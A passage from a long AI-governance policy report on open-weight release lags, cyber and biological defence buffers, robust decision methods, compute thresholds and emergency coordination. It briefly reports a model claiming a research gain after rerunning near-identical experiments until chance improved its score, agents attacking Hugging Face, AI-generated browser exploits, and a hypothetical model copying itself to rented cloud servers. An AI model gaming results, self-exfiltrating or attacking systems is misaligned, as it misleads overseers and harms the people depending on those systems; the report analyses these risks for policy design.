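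If defenders get a model a month before its public release, an open-weight equivalent follows 64 days after that release, and officials take two weeks to react, defenders have about 80 days left before the equivalent is available.

### Cyberattacks

The cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, provide a real test of this buffer. AISI described them as some of the largest jumps it had seen. Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders early access to advanced models so they could find and repair flaws. Six months later, in mid-October, the best open model on Barry's index still scored slightly below both. The buffer was therefore long enough for organisations that could change their practices within a few months. Firefox and Chrome, for example, now ship updates every week.

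Weekly updates may still be too slow. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on the delay between developers publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 used published fixes to work out how to attack the current version of Firefox, and succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours.

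The $1,000 figure leaves out more than $100,000 that the researchers spent on preparation and early tests. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000. The successful attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla has since repaired. Even with these limits, the experiment shows how a buffer can run out. A defender may have months to improve its procedures, and then less than two days to protect users after publishing each fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

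Many organisations can't move as fast as a browser company. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the danger from open models after a wave of critical software flaws was disclosed in October. Lambert took the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. That seems fair as long as people repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, but we can't tell whether they do from a count of disclosed flaws.

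### Biological threats

Biological defences mostly take longer. DNA companies could extend their screening within months if governments required it, but vaccines can't be ready in advance for an unknown pathogen. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took almost 11 months to reach authorisation after scientists published the virus's genome, despite exceptional funding. An international effort aims to cut this to 100 days, but the vaccine would still have to reach billions of people. Factories, early-warning systems and better ventilation take years to build, so a buffer of four to seven months is too short unless the work starts long before a model becomes dangerous.

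The start of a biological buffer is also easy to miss. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. General capability is only a rough guide to biological skill, but the models that raised the 2025 concerns may already have downloadable equivalents. If so, the buffer ran out before anyone confirmed that it had begun. Governments should therefore start building biological defences when developers can no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof.

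### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models have substantial benefits. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs, and rely on it without fear that a company will change or withdraw it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of uses that a commercial provider might neglect, such as speech models for the Māori language and crop diagnosis for East African farmers who have no phone signal.

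Open weights also make models easier to scrutinise. Researchers need them for some safety work, including the studies described earlier, which looked for internal signs that a model recognises it is being tested. But Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so outsiders can study a model's behaviour more easily than its origins.

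Supporters also worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies can hold the most capable models, those companies and their governments decide who can use them and on what terms. Open weights weaken that control, though running the largest models still requires a powerful server.

The argument over defence is more evenly balanced. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Hugging Face has expert engineers who can start using a new model during an emergency, so its experience is good evidence that open models help skilled defenders, but weak evidence that they help organisations with less expertise, such as hospitals.

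A government acting alone could achieve little by restricting open models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning them in 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American open models would not have changed the 93-day gap in December, because the leading open model was Chinese. American users and researchers would have lost the domestic alternative, and attackers would still have had the better model.

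A narrower measure would be to review models before their developers publish the weights. Moonshot released test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, so some developers already leave time in which outsiders could test a model. Testers could fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and ask for a delay if the fine-tuned model crossed a threshold. Chinese developers would have to cooperate, and The Next Web reported in August that even the White House's voluntary reviews did not cover open models. But the workload would be small, because a model that only matches what people can already download adds little danger, and testers could concentrate on the few releases each year that set a new record for open models.

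## Testing an intervention against different futures

How much time a control gains depends on how AI develops, which nobody can forecast well. If an official chooses the policy that works best under the most likely forecast, that choice is only as reliable as the forecast.

A debate about terrorism insurance shows how much can depend on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a law that protected insurers against losses from very large attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the research organisation RAND ran a model on thousands of combinations of assumptions, varying that payment from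 nothing to the full loss along with 16 other uncertain factors. Renewal saved money across a wide range of these combinations. The two agencies would have reached a different answer with almost any assumption other than zero.

### Robust Decision Making

RAND calls this method Robust Decision Making. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI regulators are in this position because neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do.

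The method has five steps:

1. List the policies, the goals and the uncertain factors.
2. Calculate how each policy performs in many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Find what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those failures, compare the costs, and test it again.
5. Name the signs that would show which future is arriving.

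RAND used it to test a 2005 plan that a water agency in southern California had written without considering climate change. A future counted as a failure if the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the original estimate, which happened in about 120 of 200 futures. Most of these shared three conditions: less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and larger effects of climate on imported water. The plan could succeed unless all three occurred together.

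The agency could have prepared for the worst by spending heavily at once. RAND also tested a version of the 2005 plan that kept the initial investments but had the agency check supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra early investment, which had 25 failures.

We can test a compute threshold in the same way. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25, and society needs D years to prepare for cheaper copies. If the compute needed falls r-fold a year, the threshold fails when the copies drop below it before the preparations are finished:

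log(10) / log(r) < D

Letting r take each whole number from 2 to 10, and D each whole number from 1 to 5, gives 45 futures.

| Policy | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 33 |
| Same threshold, with defences ready a year sooner | 24 |
| Threshold of 10^24 FLOP | 21 |
| Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, with defences ready a year sooner | 13 |

The original threshold works in all nine futures where the defences take one year, but in only three of the other 36. Finishing the defences a year sooner helps nearly as much as lowering the threshold tenfold, without bringing more ordinary models under the rule. Some combinations are much more likely than others, so these counts are not probabilities, but they show that the policy is weak mainly because the defences take too long.

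### Six ways AI could develop

A fuller test needs futures that differ in kind as well as in speed. Six development paths cover the main assumptions behind current interventions.

| Path | What changes | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger central training runs | The best models need ever bigger clusters in a few places | The median forecast is three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028 |
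| Much cheaper training | Better algorithms and data give the same capability for far less compute | The compute needed probably falls 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Heavy inference | People get more out of a model by running it for longer | Nearly all leading developers train models to reason at length |
| Distributed training | One training run uses many separate sites | The largest comparable run used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold |
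| AI-driven research | AI does most of the work of developing better AI | Agents do many short research tasks, and people set the direction |
| New chip suppliers | Developers get competitive chips from outside today's supply chain | Chinese production seems well short of demand |

Several paths can occur together. For instance, AI-driven research would probably make training cheaper, and a developer could spread a training run across many sites that use domestic chips. The third path is already well advanced. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

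### How much AI research AI already does

AI-driven research could shorten the time available for every other response. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures activity, which can include a lot of wasted effort. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

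EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise since March could come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

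Whole research projects are still much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, though it reported one after repeating almost identical runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still couldn't fully match the human method. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was "far from" automating AI research, but that progress had been exceptionally fast. They tested only one invention, so the percentages are weak evidence about research in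 general.

The two sets of results are compatible because OpenAI measured tasks that researchers chose to hand over, while Owen and Bye measured an entire project, including the choice of what to try. AI can speed up research considerably by doing individual tasks, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that it has. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A summary by Globaia adds METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, mostly by assisting researchers. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

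METR measured test scores, not the compute needed to reach them, but a rough calculation shows what such a speedup could mean for a threshold. If a threefold yearly fall in required compute happened 1.9 times as fast, it would become an eightfold fall:

3^1.9 ≈ 8

The compute needed for a capability that first appeared at 10^26 FLOP would then fall to the EU's threshold in 1.1 years instead of 2.1. With the same speedup in all 45 futures above, the original threshold fails in 43, and the policy with both improvements fails in 24 instead of 13.

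AI could also speed up the response, for example by repairing software flaws, but it would do less to speed up passing a law or building a vaccine factory. The acceleration may also have limits. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that some research can't be done in parallel, and that this could delay runaway progress even after AI automates the work.

### Rating the interventions

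The ratings below are judgements about how well each measure would work if one path dominated.

| Intervention | Larger central runs | Much cheaper training | Heavy inference | Distributed training | AI-driven research | New chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Good: covers the first dangerous models | Poor: dangerous models fall below it | Poor: later computation goes uncounted | Fair: the total counts if someone declares it | Poor: the number goes out of date sooner | Fair: covers any chip, but only where the law applies |
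| Searches for large training runs | Good: big sites are visible | Poor: small sites look ordinary | Fair: large services are visible, single users aren't | Poor: each site can be small | Fair: experiments still need big clusters at first | Fair: heat and power use remain, sales records don't |
| Export controls and registries | Good: large runs need many chips | Poor: a few old chips are enough | Fair: they limit mass use, not one attack | Fair: a registry can list chips at any site | Fair: scarce chips slow experiments | Poor: buyers can go elsewhere |
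| Controls built into chips | Good: they could verify the total | Poor: older chips lack them | Fair: they count work, not its purpose | Fair: they help if every site has them | Poor: they take years to spread | Poor: new makers can leave them out |
| Capability evaluations | Good: few models to test | Fair: they don't rely on compute, but more developers need testing | Fair: testers need large budgets | Fair: they need a developer who cooperates | Fair: tests go out of date within months | Fair: foreign developers may refuse |
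| Outside checks on developers | Good: few companies to visit | Poor: too many developers | Fair: they miss users of downloaded models | Poor: a project may have no central office | Good: they can see unreleased agents | Poor: they need foreign consent |
| Societal defences | Fair: a sudden jump may come first | Good: they work whoever built the model | Good: they work however long it ran | Good: they work wherever it was trained | Fair: less time to build them | Good: they work whoever made the chips |

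Every measure aimed at developers or their hardware works well if training stays large-scale and centralized, which is the future most of their designers had in mind. If dangerous training no longer needs much compute, the first four measures all do poorly. A government that adopted all four might feel well protected even though they all depend on the same assumption.

The bottom row looks best overall, but its ratings apply mostly to misuse. Better vaccines and faster software repairs would help less against a capable model that had escaped its developer's control, so these ratings don't justify dropping outside checks.

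Some ratings may be too generous because they assume that someone acts on what a measure finds. A regulator can check this without a computer model by applying the written rules to imagined cases. Poudyal (2026) did this in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, testing the public policies of five Australian universities against 15 scenarios in which AI acted with increasing independence. When AI only assisted a person, the policies gave a usable way to decide in 16 of 25 cases. The number fell to four when people delegated tasks to AI, and to zero when AI acted autonomously. In the 50 cases where authority was unclear, the policies named somebody responsible but gave too little guidance on how to decide. Poudyal coded all the cases alone, and rules on student essays differ greatly from rules on catastrophes, but the same exercise could show whether a law names anyone who may halt a training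 run at a weekend.

### An invented example of regret

Analysts usually compare policies by expected value. They multiply a policy's benefit in each future by that future's probability, then add up the results. This works well when the probabilities are well founded, as they are for house fires. When they aren't, analysts can instead compare regret, which is how much less benefit a policy gives in a particular future than the best policy for that future. Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

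The benefit scores in this table are invented and are out of 10, with regrets in brackets. The mixture splits a budget between a threshold and societal defences. Unlike the six paths, which describe how developers make the model, the third future is about when the harm happens.

| Policy | Central training | Cheap training | Harm before release | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 9 (0) | 2 (4) | 3 (3) | 4 |
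| Societal defences | 5 (4) | 6 (0) | 4 (2) | 4 |
| Mixture | 7 (2) | 5 (1) | 6 (0) | 2 |

Minimax regret picks the mixture, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures. To compare it with the threshold by expected value, let p be the probability of central training and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely:

- Threshold alone: 9p + 2.5(1 − p)
- Mixture: 7p + 5.5(1 − p)

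The two are equal when p is 0.6, so the threshold alone has the higher expected value only if central training is more than 60 percent likely. Lempert and colleagues recommend working backward in this way, from a choice to what someone would have to believe to make it. Two officials who put p at 20 and 50 percent can stop arguing about the forecast, because both should choose the mixture. An official who puts it at 70 percent would expect a benefit of 7.05 from the threshold and 6.55 from the mixture. Choosing the mixture anyway would mean giving up half a point, which seems reasonable for someone who doubts their own forecast.

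Minimax regret also has a flaw, because adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the other policies comes out best. Suppose a fourth policy scores 10 if training becomes cheap and 0 in the other two futures. Its largest regret is 9, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score for cheap training from 6 to 10, which raises the mixture's largest regret to 5 and leaves that of societal defences at 4. Someone following the rule would now choose societal defences instead of the mixture. It is safer to use regret to find a policy's weak points than to choose between policies.

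### Signs of which future is arriving

A policy that officials can revise is only useful if they notice when to revise it.

| Path | Possible sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Larger central runs | Permits and power connections for bigger single sites | The site may serve customers instead of training models |
| Much cheaper training | A small developer matches a recent leading model with a tenth of the compute | The count may leave out a teacher model |
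| Heavy inference | Capability rises while pre-training loss stays flat | More reinforcement learning has the same effect |
| Distributed training | A run across separate sites passes 10^25 FLOP | A developer avoiding a rule won't announce it |
| AI-driven research | Agents complete projects of several days without help | Researchers may be giving them easier projects |
| New chip suppliers | A leading Chinese developer trains its largest model on schedule using only domestic chips | It may also be renting foreign chips in secret |

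A sign also has to come early enough. Suppose the top score on Epoch AI's index began rising 8 points a year faster, the difference between its two trends. The 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3 is about 3 points wide, so the extra growth would take roughly four and a half months to exceed it. By then, open-weight developers might have caught up with the first of the new models.

For AI-driven research, a warning sign that appears only at full automation would come too late. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. The measurements may also become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities AI needs for this research are getting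 harder to measure as they improve.

Even a well-chosen sign is of little use if nobody has agreed how to respond to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published measures of AI's role in its research without proposing a level at which they would trigger limits. Laws have a similar gap. Kolt and colleagues examined four prominent frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and found that all could change but none specified what information should lead to a change. They don't consider this entirely a defect, since very detailed rules can't anticipate every case. But they argue that the case for strong action can weaken with time, as the case for closing borders does once a disease has spread. If so, officials who wait for a sign before discussing the response may agree on one too late for it to help.

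### What the test can miss

The choice of futures can favour one policy over another. An analyst who left cheap training out of the invented example would make the threshold alone look much better. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of scenarios can seem arbitrary or biased, and recommend generating hundreds or thousands. This covers more values of the known factors, but the analyst still chooses which factors to include. Water planners can also use tested models of how rainfall becomes water supply. Nobody has a comparable model of how compute leads to catastrophe, so a thousand runs of a poor model may add little to a careful discussion of six paths.

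The scores can also hide value judgements. Suppose one official thinks the mixture intrudes too much on privacy and costs too much, and takes two points off its score in every future. All three policies then have a largest regret of 4, so they tie under the rule. The two officials might agree on every fact about AI and disagree only about how much privacy is worth, which is hard to see from a single score. Separate scores for safety, cost and privacy would show the disagreement, though someone would still have to weigh them against each other.

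Any list of possible futures will miss some surprises. Few analysts in 2025 would have included anything like the agents' attack on Hugging Face. General measures such as incident reporting and the authority to pause are useful partly because they don't require anyone to have imagined the particular accident.

People also change their behaviour in response to a policy. When OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models in August, the chips allocated to them fell by a further 59 percent within a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. A test that treated the restriction as a loss of compute would have greatly overstated how much it slowed the company's research.

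## Design rules for interventions that keep working

Testing a measure against different futures shows which assumptions must hold for it to work. The rules below make a wrong assumption less damaging, or at least easier to notice and correct. Each rule has drawbacks, and some of the rules conflict.

### State the assumption and the sign that it has failed

Officials who inherit a threshold need to know why their predecessors chose it, or they can't tell whether new evidence undermines it. The EU's rule, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, partly meets this need. It requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. But it doesn't specify any measurement that would require a change, which is the gap Kolt and colleagues found.

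A stronger version of the law would state the assumption behind its threshold, which is that no model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match the dangerous abilities of models trained with more. If two independent tests found otherwise, the Commission would have to review the threshold within, say, 60 days. Stating the assumption creates a legal risk, because a company could quote it in court once evidence cast doubt on it. The law should therefore add that existing duties continue during the review.

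### Trigger on several proxies

Different proxies miss different models, but the benefit of using several depends on how lawmakers combine them. Suppose two proxies make independent errors, and each misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones.

| The rule covers a model if | Dangerous models missed | Ordinary models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either proxy flags it | 9% | 9.75% |
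| Both proxies flag it | 51% | 0.25% |

The EU's rule works like the first row, since compute, tested capability or a Commission decision can each bring a model under it. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law, works like the second row. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, the heavier duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, has revenue above $50 million, and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This spares small companies, but it also lets a developer escape the heavier duties by missing any one of these thresholds. Either proxy is a sensible trigger for a short notice, but an expensive audit is better reserved for cases that meet both.

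### Authorise updates in advance, with a default

Legislatures are slow to revise technical numbers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the US House floor by mid-September. Lawmakers could avoid this delay by letting a regulator change the number, but they have been reluctant to do so.

| Law or bill | Who could change the threshold | Main limit |
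|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | No deadline |
| California's SB 1047 | A state agency, from 2027 | The governor vetoed the bill |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice | The advice binds nobody |
| An earlier federal bill | Congress, after a proposal from the energy secretary | Needs a joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A Commerce Department official | Can only raise the number |

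The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes the agency's power to update the definition. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) reports that an earlier draft of that bill gave the attorney general a similar power, which lawmakers removed to answer opponents. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the federal bill that required Congress's approval. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an official could exempt ordinary models as budgets rose, but couldn't lower the threshold to cover a dangerous model that needed less compute.

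Under all of these rules, the threshold stays the same if the people responsible do nothing, so a company that benefits from an outdated number only has to cause delay. The law can reverse this by making the threshold change by default. For example, it could require the regulator to publish a new threshold every January, and if the regulator didn't, the threshold would automatically fall to a third of its previous level. This would match a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. An automatic cut can make the threshold too low without anyone having chosen that level, so the law would also need to set a minimum.

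Changes to a rule can also delay the duties it imposes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time. A law that authorizes a regulator in advance to update rules should therefore let it change numbers and tests, but not starting dates.

### Cover danger where it first arises

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. A thief may need months to cause harm, and by then there could be copies in several countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident mostly requires that harm has already happened.

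By contrast, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. An equivalent rule for AI would require reporting the theft itself, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. However, officials would then receive many sensitive reports about thefts that lead to no harm, and their files would become a target for spies.

### Treat missing information as a reason for caution

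If a regulator treats a missing test as a pass, developers have a reason not to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already have to show that their products stay within a maximum level of risk.

For example, if a developer refuses to let outside testers switch off a model's safeguards, regulators could require it to take the precautions for the next level of danger until it agrees. Such a rule burdens anyone who finds evidence hard to produce, which may be a university rather than a reckless company. Free public testing would ease that burden. Regulators should also distinguish evidence that a developer withholds from evidence that nobody knows how to collect, since the rule would otherwise prohibit almost everything.

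### Prepare the response before the alarm

To avoid arguing during an emergency about who is in charge, a regulator and a cloud company could agree beforehand on matters such as what evidence is enough to suspend a customer's account. This means paying for staff and exercises that may never be needed.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if it failed. Even very reliable prevention eventually fails. If safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to cause harm, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 percent:

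1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the best investment against threats to human survival, and doesn't want less of it. But Mengesha argues that extra effort would now do more good in coordinating a response, because so little effort has gone into coordination. This is plausible for a cyberattack that several companies could contain together, but much less so for a disaster that nobody could reverse.

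Companies have weak incentives to fill this gap. A company that keeps emergency staff on standby pays the whole cost of a benefit that everyone shares. Vague plans also leave managers more freedom than published ones. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they didn't know where the threshold was. These games are weak evidence about AI companies, but developers also disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are.

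### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's solution is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, in which organisations record what they would do in a crisis. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside.
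3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Exercises and real incidents show where the scenarios and plans need to change.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut down the account within an hour. The cloud company plans to wait for a government order, and the responsible agency expects to need two days to issue one. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the model running for two days. The registry would reveal the conflict while there was still time to fix it.

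Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the plans. Developers may already have useful scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method for finding how accidents could arise, suggests that companies share with governments the accident scenarios they produce.

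A registry could also create false confidence. Mengesha warns that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that companies or officials may influence which scenarios the panel chooses. In other fields, the choice of scenarios has limited what governments prepared for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 of 15 US national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the government prepared. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

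The researchers' own pilot study rated 13 of 65 possible government abilities against crisis scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios. But mobilising institutions could stop the crisis in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a model's deployment. Coordination may therefore help in almost every crisis but rarely be enough to stop one. The researchers treat these results as tentative because at most two people rated each ability.

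### What other high-risk fields can teach

Mengesha draws on three fields that built coordination into their rules.

| Field | What it provides | Why it fits AI badly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | A common international scale for classifying incidents | An escaped model that has done no harm yet has no obvious place on a scale |
| Public health | A duty to report certain signals within a fixed time | Doctors can test for smallpox, but no equally clear test identifies a dangerous model |
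| US infrastructure | One agency that brings together the companies in each sector | One model may be in use in every sector, so several agencies may share responsibility |

AI also leaves governments less time to learn. Nuclear and health officials developed their procedures over decades, partly by making mistakes. If the first AI disaster could be catastrophic, governments can't wait until then to learn how to respond. Mengesha therefore proposes starting with willing companies or pairs of countries and making their procedures compatible so that others can join later.

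An EU law on digital resilience in finance is a better precedent for AI. It requires financial companies to combine related incidents that share a cause. SB 53 instead defines a catastrophe by the harm from a single incident, so ten linked attacks that each injured ten people would not meet its threshold. Gomez and colleagues' framework, which combines incidents, flagged a wave of deepfake images that would have looked minor individually. But it discarded an alleged ricin plot, so even a system designed to catch warnings can miss an important one.

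Governments can build on the emergency systems they already have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee has adapted the country's four-phase emergency system to AI, from preparation and early warning to response and recovery. But the World Internet Conference found especially clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents and cross-border exercises among the 24 countries it assessed.

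### Layers that fail together

A layered defence uses several measures in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three independent layers each miss 20 percent of cases, together they miss only 0.8 percent:

0.2³ = 0.008

Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that one event disables all three. The combined miss rate rises to 10.7 percent:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so the best improvement may not be another layer of the same kind.

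| Defence | Cases missed |
|---|---|
| Three layers with a 10% common cause | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 20% and shares the common cause | 10.1% |
| Keep three layers and halve the chance of the common cause | 5.8% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 50% but survives the common cause | 5.4% |

A mediocre safeguard can add more protection than a good one if the good one fails for the same reasons as the safeguards already in place and the mediocre one does not. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this argument about seven techniques for making models safe. The three easiest to adopt train a model on human ratings, another AI's ratings, or a weaker supervisor's answers. In an exploratory assessment, Dung and Mai judged that these three share almost all the weaknesses considered, so a developer using them together would have less protection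 than the number of techniques suggests.

The same problem affects governance.

| Common cause | Measures it could disable | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives false figures | Compute thresholds, incident reports, company evaluations | Cloud billing records, whistleblowers |
| One chip supplier makes a mistake or hides one | Sales records, location software, controls built into chips | Inspections, electricity records |
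| Dangerous training becomes cheap | Compute thresholds, searches for data centres, export controls | Vaccines, software repairs |
| Related AI models do the work and check it | Code review, automated monitoring, automated testing | Human review, simple limits on network access |

Dependence on one supplier is already causing trouble. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known its chips were being diverted to China through Megaspeed. Senators questioned an earlier statement that he had counted every chip shipped there. If officials depend on Nvidia for both the sales records and the location software, they need a third source that Nvidia doesn't control.

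Using another company's AI as a checker may help less than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, many of which shared failures. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself.

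The 10 percent in the calculation is invented, and nobody has measured the true figure for any set of AI policies. Officials can still ask what single event would defeat both measures in each pair. They should also remember that an attacker can look for a weakness that several layers share, whereas an accident gets past every layer only by chance.

### Where the rules conflict

Frequent threshold updates make it harder for companies to know what the law will require. Bertuzzi described the EU's outdated threshold as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. One compromise is to change the threshold on a fixed date and apply the new one only to training runs that begin afterwards. A developer could start a run just before the change to avoid the new threshold, but it would know its duties before spending the money.

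A small regulator can handle broad notice duties only if it reserves full reviews for far fewer models. Suppose that reading a short notice takes half a day and a full review takes 60 days. For the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028, the notices would take about 83 working days. Full reviews would take 9,900 days, or 45 years of work for one person at 220 days a year. The EU's 36-person team could not do that much in a year, even if it did nothing else.

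A power to halt models needs limits that make it hard to abuse. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even one the developer used only internally. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits seem well chosen because they let officials act quickly but make a long restriction harder to defend.

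It is harder to decide how much evidence an order should need. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Three newer federal proposals would all let the government block such models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would allow emergency halts almost immediately but delay most other measures for 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall to about a fifth during that delay.

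Lowering the standard of evidence causes more false alarms. Suppose one warning sign in 1,000 reflects a real emergency, and an alarm catches 90 percent of real emergencies but goes off for 2 percent of harmless signs. Out of 1,000 signs, it would produce about 20 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about 4 percent of alarms would be real. If an independent second check confirmed 90 percent of the real alarms but only 5 percent of the false ones, about 45 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real. The first alarm should therefore trigger a reversible step that causes little disruption, such as disconnecting a model from the internet and saving its records. A longer halt can wait for the second check, unless waiting would let the harm become irreversible. Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

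### Redesigning a reporting duty

Suppose a law requires only that a developer notify the regulator after training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The six rules would change it as follows.

| Rule | Change to the law | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumption | The law says that models below the line are not expected to have certain dangerous abilities. An independent test that finds one triggers a review | Arguments over which tests count |
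| Use several proxies | A developer must also report if it spends $1 billion a year on AI development, or if a model passes a dangerous-capability test | More notices to read |
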